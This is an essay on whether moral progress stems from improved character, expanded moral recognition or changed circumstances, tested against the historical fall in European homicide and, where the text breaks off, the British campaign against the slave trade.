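# Whether moral progress comes from better human character or from better recognition of who matters

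## What is in dispute, and how a case could settle it

Moral progress is change that is morally for the better. It can occur in people's beliefs, actions or character, or in how their institutions work. The standard examples are the abolition of slavery, the end of foot-binding in China and votes for women. Few of the philosophers and historians who now write about these changes doubt that they were improvements, but they disagree about what improved.

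A smaller reform illustrates the disagreement. Many parts of Europe once barred foreigners from inheriting property, and if a German who owned property in France died, the French state took it. The French National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, uses the story to illustrate the power of reasoning, but there are other possible explanations. One observer might say that the French had become kinder or fairer, and were no longer willing to take a dead man's property from his family. Another might say that their character had changed little, but they had come to recognise that a foreigner could be wronged. A third might point to trade, since seizing foreigners' estates scares off merchants and invites neighbouring states to do the same, so perhaps the rule had come to cost more than it brought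 in.

Each reading can be generalized into a theory of moral progress. On the *character account*, moral progress consists mainly in improved moral dispositions. On the *recognition account*, it consists mainly in giving due moral weight to those whom people had excluded or discounted. On the *circumstances account*, better conduct comes mainly from changes in costs, institutions, knowledge and power, and character and recognition are secondary. Hardly anyone denies that each factor has contributed, so the dispute is about proportions, which makes it harder to settle. It still matters in practice, because someone who wants more progress of the same kind would work on upbringing under the first account, argument and testimony under the second, and laws and prices under the third.

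"Character" can mean two things. *Inborn moral nature* is the set of moral capacities and tendencies that people have from birth, and only biological means could change it. *Acquired character* is the set of lasting dispositions, such as kindness, fairness and self-control, that upbringing and culture form. People often defend a claim about one with evidence about the other. For example, proof that adults have grown gentler since the Middle Ages would not be evidence that human nature has changed. Nor could we tell whether adults in ancient Egypt were as gentle as modern ones from proof that Egyptian babies had the same moral endowment as babies today.

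Current psychology gives some reason to take the acquired part seriously. In *Possibilities of Moral Progress in the Face of Evolution*, the philosopher Julia Hermann (2016) reports Chris Zarpentine's argument that society shapes people's judgements of fairness more strongly than their genes do. But upbringing does not necessarily widen moral concern. *Moral circle constriction* (Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which younger children were more likely than older ones to judge distant others, including other species, worthy of help or protection. If that pattern holds, people learn some of the indifference that reformers fight. However, these findings concern judgement rather than conduct, and a child gives up very little by saying whom to help.

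### Two senses of progress, two dimensions of the circle

The definition of moral progress can settle the dispute before any case is examined. *Moral progress*, a survey of recent philosophy by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, any morally desirable change counts, from a father learning patience to a worldwide fall in murder. The narrow sense counts only changes that pass some further test. The best-known test, from Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, requires that people's moral powers, such as moral reasoning, motivation and virtue, either bring the change about or themselves improve. If a tyrant dies of cancer, his subjects are better off, but this test does not count the change as moral progress.

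The narrow sense of moral progress may well be right for some purposes, but it rules out the circumstances account by definition. In the case of the French inheritance law, if the Assembly acted only because confiscation frightened merchants, then in the narrow sense there was no moral progress to explain. The opposite restriction is just as unfair to the character account. Sauer and colleagues quote the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who would apply the term "only to events, institutions, and practices", never to individuals. A fair comparison needs the broad sense, which leaves us to find out in each case whether anyone's moral powers brought about the change.

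Recognition also has two parts. A being has *moral standing* if it counts morally in its own right, so that harm to it is a wrong done to it. The *moral circle* is the set of beings that a person or society treats as having moral standing. In *My first paper is out!*, a summary of his article on the subject, the philosopher Rafael Ruiz (2026) objects that talk of an expanding circle confuses its *width*, meaning which beings are in it, with its *depth*, meaning how much weight each of them gets. He illustrates the difference with two solids that can contain exactly the same beings. In a "moral cylinder", which he takes to be Singer's view, comparable interests get equal weight no matter whose they are. In a "moral cone", which he associates with the philosopher Shelly Kagan and with most ordinary people, everyone may count, but weight decreases with distance from oneself and one's family.

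The distinction changes how much of history looks. Ruiz points out that women rarely had no standing at all, as a rock has none, so they mostly gained depth. He also thinks that weight can be negative, as when people regard the destruction of enemy soldiers or swarms of insects as good in itself.

A critic who finds that husbands in some past century believed one could wrong a wife has refuted the recognition account's claim about width, meaning who counts at all. The account could still be right about depth, meaning how much they count, since a wife's interests may have counted for a fifth of a husband's. But nobody can observe moral weight directly. If the only sign that a group's weight rose is that people began to treat the group better, then saying its weight rose just redescribes the improvement. The account needs some independent sign, such as what people said, what they argued about,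 or what they gave up for the group when they could have kept it.

Some progress fits neither dimension well. When a society stops condemning interracial marriage or lending money at interest, its view of the act changes first. Philosophers use the term *demoralization* for this kind of change, in which people stop treating something as morally wrong. Ruiz warns against redescribing every such change as a change in the moral weight given to the people who marry or lend. If the moral circle is defined broadly enough to cover every improvement, its expansion becomes another name for moral progress and no longer identifies a particular cause.

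### How the dispute developed

Writers of very different outlooks have agreed for more than two centuries that people are not born morally better than they used to be. Immanuel Kant held in the 1780s that human beings of every era are born with the same predispositions for the use of reason, including moral reason. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, shows that he could have held instead that these predispositions develop through inheritance, since he believed that different climates had drawn out different skin colours over many generations and that children inherited the result. But he thought the evidence about reason pointed the other way. Kleingeld suggests that he also wanted to protect the moral equality of all human beings. If later generations were born with more developed moral faculties, earlier ones would have been less able to recognise and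 obey the moral law.

Kant thought that human learning grows, while inborn nature stays fixed. Each generation passes its learning on through teaching and institutions, and the next must start again from the basics. The process starts in self-interest. People are drawn to both company and conflict, a mixture Kant called "unsocial sociability", and the damage they do one another drives them to accept laws, and eventually drives states towards a federation. Peace gives education room to improve, and only then do people come to uphold peace for moral reasons. In the terms used here, circumstances change first and acquired character follows. Kant called his own age civilised to excess and still far from moral.

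Kant also made an exception for women. He thought that their moral predisposition never fully develops and that they need permanent guardians. Kleingeld finds that this directly contradicts Kant's general theory of human beings. Kant had thought about moral equality as hard as any of his contemporaries, so a lack of moral seriousness does not obviously explain the lapse. Supporters of the recognition account would cite it as an example of the failure they describe.

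The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, argued at greater length that human nature is constant. In *Social Environment and Moral Progress*, Wallace (1913) defined character as a person's whole set of mental faculties and emotions, which he thought strongly hereditary. He argued that heredity alone does not accumulate gains, because the children of exceptional people tend to fall back towards the average. Character could therefore advance only if people of better character left more descendants, and he saw no sign that they had. As evidence that character had not advanced, he cited the moral teaching of Socrates, Confucius and the Buddha, the hymns of the Vedas, and travellers' reports of honesty and kindness among Polynesians and Aboriginal Australians. Conduct had changed, and his most striking example was slavery, which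 the most civilised peoples of antiquity thought justifiable, and for which the owners of Jamaican sugar estates suffered no disgrace among their relatives in England. He attributed such changes to the social environment.

Wallace is more confident than his evidence warrants. The finest literature of an age records its ideals, and the historian Lecky had warned in *History of European Morals From Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869) that the age of the highest moral teaching is often not the age of the best general practice. A bigger problem is how Wallace defines character. He granted that people learn from those around them to hold back their passions and that these restraints become habitual, but he called the result only the appearance of a changed character. A lifelong habit of self-control is acquired character in the sense used here. Wallace therefore has an argument that inborn nature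 did not change, but his denial that acquired character changed rests only on his definition.

Lecky supplied the image that defenders of the recognition account later adopted. He wrote that people are born with benevolent affections much weaker than their selfish ones, and that the function of morals is to reverse that order. Benevolence at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally it affects how people treat animals. In this picture a disposition expands, which would put Lecky with the character account. Yet he also observed that a humane Roman could enjoy the gladiatorial games, and that a humane Tudor Englishman, who would have found them atrocious, enjoyed sports that Lecky's own readers condemned. All three prized humanity as a virtue but differed over what it forbade. Lecky held both accounts and seems not to have felt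 any need to choose between them.

In his Gifford Lecture *Moral Progress*, given in the late 1940s, the philosopher Alexander Macbeath separated moral goodness from moral enlightenment. Goodness is loyalty to whatever ideal one's society recognises, and he saw little evidence that advanced peoples had more of it. Enlightenment is the quality of the ideal, and there he did see progress, both in who counts as a neighbour and in what being a neighbour involves. He doubted, however, that people had developed new powers of insight. Trade and even conquest had brought strangers into contact, which let people apply the insight they already had. He used the Crow of the North American plains to show how much else may have to change. They were friendly and helpful among themselves, but their honours, their societies and even their religious visions presupposed enemies, and their way of life collapsed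 when the United States government forbade them to fight their neighbours. Macklin took the same side in 1977, holding, as Hermann reports her view, that moral progress expresses changes in moral beliefs and not in human nature.

Singer gave the recognition account a mechanism, which is the need to justify our conduct to others. To defend my conduct to my group, I must offer reasons the others can accept, so I cannot say that my interests count for more because they are mine. By the same reasoning, I cannot say that my society's interests count for more because it is my society. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator: a person who steps on for a short ride may have trouble getting off before the top. For him, the top is equal consideration for the similar interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He illustrates the bottom with a Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC. It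 praises Pythion of Megara for killing seven men in battle and then, evidently without counting those seven, for "having brought sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth".

One can doubt how much moral progress Singer's escalator of reason explains. Singer concedes that almost nobody gives strangers' interests as much consideration as their own, although most people can reason well. And the argument could have been put to Pythion's mourners as easily as to the National Assembly, so something else must explain why it worked when it did.

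Hermann asks whether the key to moral progress lies in the capacities of individuals or in the circumstances in which they act, think and feel, which is how philosophers now mostly frame the question. She places Singer on the side of capacities, since reasoning is one, and Philip Kitcher, who regards ethics as a social technology that people devised to remedy failures of altruism and refined as new problems arose, on the side of circumstances. In 2016 she argued that the two matter equally and support each other. Knowledge of what causes poverty, for instance, informs moral education, and moral education produces some of the people who seek that knowledge. In a later paper, *The dynamics of moral progress*, she gives more weight to circumstances and calls changes in socio-economic and epistemic conditions the main motor of moral progress. Hanno Sauer takes a more radical position in *Butchering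 Benevolence* (2019), arguing that institutions should make the limits of human psychology irrelevant instead of trying to stretch them. Markets already do some of this by getting strangers who feel nothing for one another to cooperate. Others defend the opposite proposal, to improve human nature itself by biomedical means.

### A worked example

A small invented calculation makes it easier to see how the accounts differ in what they predict. Suppose that a person refrains from a profitable harm when

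c × w × b > k

Here c is the person's general concern for others, w is the weight they give the victim's group, b is the size of the harm avoided, and k is what the person gives up by refraining. The character account concerns c, the recognition account concerns w, and the circumstances account mainly concerns k, though better knowledge can also act through b when people discover that a practice does more harm than they thought.

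Let c be 0.5, w be 0.2, b be 100 and k be 15. The left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is below 15, so the person does the harm. Any one of three changes would prevent it. If w rises to 0.4, the left side becomes 20. If c rises to 0.9, it becomes 18. If k falls to 8, the original 10 is above it. An onlooker who watched only this group would see the same improvement each time. Even after learning that people now care more about the group, the onlooker could not tell whether c or w had risen, because the two enter only as a product.

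The differences appear once the case includes a second group, whose weight is 0.18, and the person's own group, whose weight is 1 and whose members suffer a smaller harm of 25.

| What changes | First group | Second group | Own group, smaller harm | First group, with the cost at 15 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 against 15: harm | 9 against 15: harm | 12.5 against 15: harm | 10 against 15: harm |
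| w for the first group rises to 0.4 | 20 against 15: no harm | 9 against 15: harm | 12.5 against 15: harm | 20 against 15: no harm |
| c rises to 0.9 | 18 against 15: no harm | 16.2 against 15: no harm | 22.5 against 15: no harm | 18 against 15: no harm |
| k falls to 8 | 10 against 8: no harm | 9 against 8: no harm | 12.5 against 8: no harm | 10 against 15: harm |

When people come to care more about others in general, they treat everyone better, but when they come to recognize that a particular group matters, only that group benefits. People may also treat everyone better because doing so requires less sacrifice, but that improvement disappears when the sacrifice is required again.

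If w is zero, no amount of kindness helps the victim, because the kindness is multiplied by zero. This is how the recognition account explains people who were tender at home and merciless abroad. If c is zero, recognition doesn't help either, because a person can grant that the victim counts for as much as anyone and still not care about anyone.

### Five questions to put to a case

The calculation suggests four questions about any reform, and the speed of the change suggests another.

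1. Did the treatment of other groups improve too?
2. Was the change too fast for character to have altered?
3. Did it reverse when conditions changed?
4. Did conduct within the group improve?
5. Did people act better when it was costly and nobody enforced it?

Improvement across many groups at once suggests a change in character or cost rather than recognition of a single group, but this inference can fail in both directions. A modest gain in character can protect only one group and so look like recognition of that group. With c at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the first group reaches 16 and escapes harm, while the second reaches 14.4 and does not. A single argument can also raise the weight of several groups together. The appeal to brotherhood in 1790, for example, was meant for all mankind, although Singer remarks that its male bias is now apparent.

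Rapid change is the strongest evidence against explanations based on inborn nature. Biological change in a whole population takes many generations, so a reform completed within a century or two almost certainly owes nothing to it. Acquired character can change faster, but it forms largely in childhood, so a society's character changes mostly as one generation replaces another. If the same adults reverse their conduct within five years, generational replacement is too slow to explain it. Recognition and cost can both change within months. The date of a law can be a misleading measure of speed, because a parliament may vote in a day on a view that took two generations to form. A slow change is compatible with all three accounts.

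Reversals are the best evidence for the circumstances account, provided that little besides the conditions has changed. The French inheritance reform was partly reversed within a few years, when the Napoleonic Code limited the right to foreigners whose own countries granted it to the French. The limit lasted until 1819. Lawmakers who cared about foreigners as such would not have required reciprocity. Wallace describes a harsher case, in which conduct got worse as bad conduct became more rewarding. When the textile mills became hugely profitable, their owners took children of five or six from the workhouses and worked them from six in the morning until seven in the evening, or longer, whipping them to keep them awake. English character is unlikely to have collapsed in a few decades. But recognition can also reverse, for instance when propaganda persuades people that a group matters less, and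 a reform that never reverses may have lasted only because conditions happened to stay favourable.

People most often forget to ask whether conduct within the group also changed. If masters stopped beating servants from another people but went on beating their own sons as before, a general growth of kindness is an unlikely cause. If they stopped both, recognition of the outgroup (people seen as outsiders) cannot be the whole explanation. But better policing would also improve conduct within the group, so such improvement does not prove that character improved. Groups also seldom value all their members equally. Children, wives and the poor may have counted for little, and in that case gentler treatment of them is a gain in the depth of recognition.

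The remaining question is how people behave when circumstances no longer help them behave well. Wallace thought that the approval of others makes people look better than they are until some great temptation reveals their real nature. Lecky gives the example of a man who is about to steal but stops when he notices a policeman. His restraint has no moral value, and if conscience and fear both moved him, the fear reduces his merit. In the numerical example, suppose the cost rises to 17. People who changed in c or w still refrain, with 18 and 20, while those who had merely enjoyed a low cost do the harm again. So if people behave well despite a high cost and with nobody watching, that is evidence against the circumstances account, but it doesn't show whether their character or their recognition improved. Those who behave well under such conditions are also often few, and a brave minority may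 have little to do with why a whole society changed.

Lecky adds a complication for all of these tests. Punishment may persuade someone already half inclined to do right, each such choice strengthens the better motive, and in time that motive may be enough without the threat of punishment. Kant's peace follows the same pattern, since it is made from self-interest and later kept from conviction. A society could therefore pass the hardest test today even if circumstances alone started the change. The order can also be reversed, when people who have recognised a group's claims pass laws that give others a self-interested reason not to harm its members. Different factors can therefore be responsible for a reform's start, spread and survival.

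Even at a single moment, the shares may have no definite size. In the first group, if c rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while w stays at 0.2, the product is 14 and the harm continues. If w rises to 0.28 while c stays at 0.5, the product is again 14. If both rise, the product is 19.6, well above the cost, and the harm stops. Neither change would have been enough alone, so it makes no sense to ask which one stopped the harm.

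No single finding can decide a case, but a pattern of findings can make one account much more likely than the others. Recognition would explain a case more easily than character or circumstances if one group gained while comparable groups did not, and if the same adults changed their conduct within a few years, treated one another no better than before, and kept to the new conduct when it was expensive and no law required it. A general improvement over several generations, both within the group and outside it, would favour acquired character if it outlasted the penalties that once supported it. An improvement would favour circumstances if it arrived with a new law or price, reached everyone affected by that change, and ended when the change was reversed.

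## The fall of homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

The best evidence that people's character has improved at any time in recorded history is the fall of everyday killing in Europe. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner pooled about 390 estimates of local homicide rates from more than ninety publications and combined them with the national statistics that most western European countries began to keep in the nineteenth century. His averages for yearly killings per 100,000 people are 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth, 2.6 in the nineteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. His regional averages follow, with those based on fewer than five estimates in brackets.

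| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | (3) | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
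| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Homicide fell first in England and the Low Countries. Scandinavian towns were still very violent around 1600, but by 1754, when Sweden began to count deaths nationally, its annual homicide rate was 1.3 per 100,000 people. In much of Italy the rate fell sharply only after the mid-nineteenth century. Rates across western Europe reached their lowest point around 1950, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000, and then rose until the early 1990s.

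Our World in Data (2024) extends a later version of Eisner's series to 2023 with death records from the World Health Organization. The European Union had 0.91 homicides per 100,000 people in 2023, according to Italy's statistics office, Istat. Italy, once very violent, now has one of the lowest rates in the Union. Eurostat counted 3,953 homicides in the Union in 2024, 11% fewer than in 2014, although the number had risen every year since 2021 (The Brussels Times, *Sexual violence offences nearly double in EU over a decade*, 2026). In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics counted 522 victims in the year to March 2025, or 0.86 per 100,000, the lowest rate since 1977. The total fell to 499 in the year to September 2025 (Roch Valley Radio, *Homicides in England and Wales at lowest level since 1980s*).

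### How far to trust the numbers

Historians have to estimate medieval homicide rates because no government published them. When royal judges came to London in 1278, their clerks recorded 145 killings since the judges' last visit twenty-five years before, or about six a year. The annual rate was about 15 per 100,000 people if London had 40,000 inhabitants, as Eisner assumes, or about 7 if it had 80,000.

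Population estimates are a serious weakness throughout. Newer estimates for late sixteenth-century Sussex are nearly four times the ones an earlier historian used, and they cut the county's homicide rate from 10.1 to 3.0. Small towns also produce extreme rates. A famous rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford comes from four years of coroners' rolls in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who compiled it had excluded two years with few killings as incomplete.

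The sources also count different things. Coroners' inquests record victims, trial records list defendants, and some German towns kept lists of people they had banished for homicide, often after the suspect had fled. Eisner attributes the apparent collapse in German towns' rates soon after 1400 to a change from banishment lists to trial records. In England, almost no usable records survive from between about 1350 and 1559. Missing cases can instead hide part of the decline. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so early rates based on trial records may be far too low.

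Better medicine makes the fall in violence look larger than it was, because many people who once died of a stab wound would now survive it. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about a quarter of homicide victims died at once and another quarter within a day. If modern doctors could save nearly all the rest, as the historian Eric Monkkonen argued, better treatment could roughly halve the homicide rate. But Europe's rate fell between tenfold and fiftyfold, and in northern Europe most of the fall came before doctors could do much for the wounded.

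Homicide may be a good guide to lesser violence, though this too is open to doubt. In several Swedish towns in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, recorded assaults rose and fell with homicides. Recent British evidence also supports this. *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026) reports that violent incidents in the national crime survey, which includes those not reported to the police, fell by 79% between 1995 and the year to June 2026.

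Some historians think the medieval figures are too poor to support any trend, and accept a decline only for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, in places with good records. They may be right about the Middle Ages, but the later decline is large enough on its own to need an explanation. In Kent, where an unbroken series of indictments begins in 1560, the rate fell from between 3 and 6 homicides per 100,000 people a year to between 0.3 and 0.7 over about four hundred years.

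### Who killed whom

The recognition account does not easily explain this decline, because medieval killers and their victims mostly belonged to the same group. They were neighbours or acquaintances of similar rank, and a typical killing began as a quarrel between men who had been drinking. Two of the London killings of 1278 followed a game of chess. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45% of recorded homicides took place in or just outside a tavern.

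Nobody denied that victims such as a fellow butcher had moral standing. Homicide was a serious crime throughout Europe, and a killer who escaped punishment commonly had to compensate the victim's family.

Eisner estimates that women were 7% of homicide victims between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the overall rate was about 30 per 100,000 people, and 27% in the eighteenth century, when it was about 3. These figures imply that male victims fell from about 28 per 100,000 people to about 2, while female victims fell from about 2 to 0.8, so women gained much less than men. If growing recognition had driven the decline, women, whose interests men had discounted, should have gained more than the men whom other men already treated as equals.

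Some of the decline may reflect greater recognition of the interests of the poor, since nobles in fourteenth-century Venice seem to have attacked people of lower rank more often than the reverse. But that would explain only a small part of the decline, which consisted mostly of fewer fights between equals.

The same figures count against a simple version of the character account. In thirteenth-century England, about 5% of killings were within the family, at an overall rate of 22. By the 1850s and 1860s, the share was 55%, at a rate of 1. Family killings therefore roughly halved, from 1.1 to 0.55, while all others fell more than fortyfold. The comparison is rough, since the counties and records differ, but the gap is too big to ignore. If men had simply become kinder or better at controlling their tempers, their wives and children should have benefited more. Either people learned a restraint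 that applied mainly in public, or something about public quarrels changed.

Eisner himself proposes the decline of honour as an explanation. A man whose neighbours expected him to answer an insult with a knife lost respect, credit and customers if he walked away. From about the middle of the seventeenth century, people in northern Europe began to find insults much less alarming. Once a man could ignore an insult without losing his place in the community, he needed less self-control to refrain from violence.

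### Elias's civilizing process

The German sociologist Norbert Elias offered the best-known explanation in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), decades before historians plotted the decline. In the Middle Ages, a lord with armed followers could take what he wanted and had to be ready to defend what he had, so quick anger was useful to him. Between the late Middle Ages and the seventeenth century, kings gradually gained a monopoly of force over large territories, and nobles lost their role as independent warriors. A noble now had to seek advancement at court, where he depended on the favour of others and could ruin himself by drawing his sword over an insult. He learned to hide his feelings, read other people's, and plan ahead.

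Trade had a similar effect on people who never saw a court. As roads became safer and markets grew, merchants and craftsmen came to depend on a long chain of suppliers, customers and creditors, many of them strangers, who would deal with them only if they were predictable. Because restraint was now useful in business, parents and teachers trained children in it, until people felt ashamed of an outburst even when nobody was there to punish them. Meanwhile, courtly manners spread from the nobility to the ranks below.

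In this theory, circumstances shape people's acquired character, but their inborn nature stays the same. Wallace thought character was permanent, so he would have called the whole development a change of appearances.

Steven Pinker made the theory famous again in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of violence from prehistory to the present. He describes several declines in violence, including those in war and cruel punishment, and uses Eisner's rates as the main evidence for the decline in homicide. Like Elias, he credits large kingdoms and commerce. He thinks human nature contains both violent impulses and "better angels" such as self-control, and that changed conditions led people to act on the better motives more often. He explains the rise in crime after 1960 as a partial reversal of the same process, when popular culture came to admire spontaneity and despise restraint.

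If Elias was right, the upper classes should have become peaceful first. The evidence is scattered but mostly fits. Nobles were about 4% of the population of Venice between 1324 and 1406 but committed 22% of recorded assaults and 20% of rapes. In one rural area of fourteenth-century England, the local elite committed about a third of recorded homicides. The historian Pieter Spierenburg argues that wealthy churchgoers in Amsterdam gave up violence after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. On Sardinia, where the homicide rate was still 35 to 40 per 100,000 people in the late eighteenth century, nobles killed at the same rate as everyone else.

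Eisner, in *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, also draws on a study of violent deaths among all 1,513 rulers of 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800, and argues that elites became less violent before the general population did. This evidence is indirect, because a king's chance of being murdered depends on his guards and on how settled the succession is, so it could fall without nobles becoming less violent. Eisner also finds that regions and periods with more printed books had fewer homicides. Books account statistically for 54% of the variation, and he suggests that reading trained people in self-control. But literacy, trade, schooling and government all grew in these centuries, and almost any of them would correlate with the fall in homicide.

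Laboratory measures of self-control go back only decades, so researchers cannot use them to compare medieval Europeans with modern ones. Eisner can point out that impulsive people today commit more violence, which makes Elias's mechanism plausible. But the claim that average self-control rose rests largely on the fall in violence it is meant to explain.

### Habit or deterrence

According to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell prefer a simpler explanation, that killing declined largely because early modern states became better at keeping the peace, not because people suddenly became less motivated to kill. This is enough for the circumstances account, because a man who still wants to stab his rival may leave him alone if he expects to hang for it.

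The law did become harsher at about the time homicide fell. In the late fourteenth century, a Zurich butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had insulted his family. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", made him pay the victim's family, and let him return to a respectable life. Zurich's authorities fought over that category between 1480 and 1530, and the supporters of public peace won. Across continental Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges took over the settling of killings from families and began to punish them as crimes. As a modern parallel, Eisner calculates that in Honduras, with a homicide rate of about 80, the average punishment is one year in prison per murder.

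The regional pattern fits less well with the idea that stronger states reduced homicide. Medieval and early modern Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, yet remained violent. England had weak armed forces and little central bureaucracy, but became peaceful early. Homicide rates also fell in the Low Countries without a strong central state, and in Swedish towns after about 1630 without a matching increase in state intervention.

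The historian Randolph Roth found the most striking exception in colonial New England. Among European settlers, the homicide rate was over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637, dropped to between seven and nine for the next four decades, and reached about one by the end of the eighteenth century. Roth found no link between the decline and stronger courts or better policing. The first drop was also far too quick for a new generation to have grown up with better habits.

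Eisner suggests that trust in the state may matter more than its power to punish. A man who expects a court to deal fairly with his enemy has less reason to take revenge, whether or not he fears punishment. This is still a change in circumstances, and it might explain why homicide stayed common in Italy, where people were well policed but distrusted their rulers.

A test of whether habit or deterrence restrains people would remove the police and leave the people as they were. Something close to this happened in Denmark in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the police force. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes later reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred, and that thefts also multiplied. Fear of arrest had clearly kept some Danes from stealing. Its effect on killing is harder to judge, because the resistance and the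 occupiers were both killing people for political reasons. A fair test would count only ordinary quarrels that turned deadly. If fear of arrest prevents such killings, their number should jump within months of the police disappearing, but if restraint is a habit, it should rise slowly, as children grow up without learning it.

The rise in violence after about 1960 is a second, weaker test. Homicide increased in Western states even though they had not lost control of their territory and medicine was improving. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, finds that both the long decline and this rise came mainly from changes in fighting between men in public, and thinks that changing ideals of how to live may explain them. This favours habit over deterrence, but not decisively, since an offender's chance of punishment can fall even where police forces grow. If better character did reduce violence,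 the improvement could be partly reversed within a generation.

Habit and deterrence probably both contributed. Deterrence explains why a man holds back when he is tempted, but it explains less well the killings that come from quarrels, revenge or loss of temper, which according to the ONS still make up half of homicides in England and Wales. People in a rage are bad at weighing consequences, so a large fall in killings of this kind suggests that fewer quarrels now reach the point of rage.

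### Whether executions changed inborn temperament

The anthropologists Peter Frost and Henry Harpending proposed a more radical version of the character account in *Western Europe, State Formation, and Genetic Pacification* (2015). They estimated that by the late Middle Ages courts condemned 0.5% to 1% of all men in each generation to death, and that perhaps as many more offenders died at the scene of the crime or in prison. If these men were violent by temperament and their deaths meant they left fewer children, each generation would be born slightly calmer than the last.

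The usual formula for such selection is R = h² × S, where R is the change in the average in the next generation, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on genetically, and S is the difference between the parents' average and that of their whole generation.

Suppose the hypothesis is given greatly favourable assumptions, with the dead being exactly the most violent 2% of men and none of them leaving a child. The average violent temperament of the remaining men would then be about 0.05 standard deviations lower. Courts executed far fewer women, so the reduction for both parents together (S) would be about half that, 0.025. If heritability (h²) is 0.5, the average would fall by about 0.012 standard deviations per generation (R), or 0.25 over twenty generations, about five hundred years. If people kill when their violent temperament exceeds a fixed threshold, this would reduce a homicide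 rate of 40 per 100,000 to about 16, whereas Eisner's averages fell from 41 to 1.4.

Real selection must have been much weaker. Courts hanged many thieves, and some of the condemned already had children. Medieval judges also tended to spare men who killed in passion or in defence of their honour, and reserved certain death for the most premeditated murders. Impulsive killers, the men the gallows are supposed to have removed under this hypothesis, were therefore the most likely to survive. Eisner's records from seventeen cities show executions falling along with homicide in the early modern period, so selection was weakening while homicide continued to decline.

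Some changes happened so fast that they are even harder to explain by genetics. Sweden's large decline took about five generations, in which the generous calculation above would lower a rate of 40 only to 32. The first drop in New England took less than one generation, as did the European rise after 1960. Twin studies find that genes account for part of the difference in aggression among people living now, but that doesn't mean the difference between 1400 and today is genetic. Height, for example, is highly heritable, but Europeans grew taller because they ate better.

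Ancient DNA could in principle settle whether genetic change contributed to the fall in homicide. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the genomes of thousands of ancient people with those of living ones, and reported in 2024 that natural selection had altered hundreds of genetic variants in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. Their findings make it harder to argue that human biology has not changed since the Stone Age. But their main results concern traits such as skin colour, disease risk and body fat, and have no direct bearing on aggression. Current genetic scores for aggression predict very little even in living people, and a variant that makes boys disruptive at school today need not have made medieval men more likely to kill. Genetic change may have made a minor contribution to the decline, but there is so far no direct evidence that it did.

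### Peace among neighbours and violence abroad

A homicide rate leaves out most of what a society does to outsiders. It excludes deaths in war, and Roth's New England rates cover only killings among European colonists. He found that those killings became rarer as the colonists came to feel intense Protestant and racial solidarity during wars against the Native population and the French. Hostility toward these enemies united the colonists and also made them more dangerous to outsiders.

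Buchanan and Powell's theory of moral inclusion would predict this. They think people develop exclusive moral attitudes when they detect signs that outsiders threaten them, and more inclusive ones when conditions are safe. A frontier war can therefore reconcile neighbours and make them more hostile to everyone else.

If Europeans had become kinder in general, they should also have treated people overseas better. Greater self-control need not have had that effect, because it helps people carry out any plan without being distracted by anger, including running a disciplined army or a plantation. By the first half of the eighteenth century, when the English homicide rate was only about 2 per 100,000 a year, English merchants were among the leading slave traders in the Atlantic.

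## The British campaign against the slave trade and slavery

When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, Britain had more to lose from the ban than any other country. Figueroa and Fouka report in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023) that British ships carried more than half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that Britain's West Indian colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Yet Parliament later abolished slavery in those colonies, and the navy spent decades hunting other nations' slave ships.

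The campaign began with the Quakers, a small Protestant sect, whose first petition to Parliament in 1783 achieved nothing. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican, collected evidence from sailors in the slaving ports, and the evangelical MP William Wilberforce put the case in the Commons. The campaigners relied mainly on petitions. They attacked only the trade, because most of them expected slavery itself to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives.

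| Year | Main demand | Petitions | Signatures | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | Action against the slave trade | about 100 | at least 60,000 | Limited the number of captives a ship could carry |
| 1792 | An end to the slave trade | 519 | about 390,000 | The Commons voted to end it gradually, but the Lords let the matter drop |
| 1833 | An end to slavery | over 5,000 | about 1.3 million | Passed the Slavery Abolition Act |

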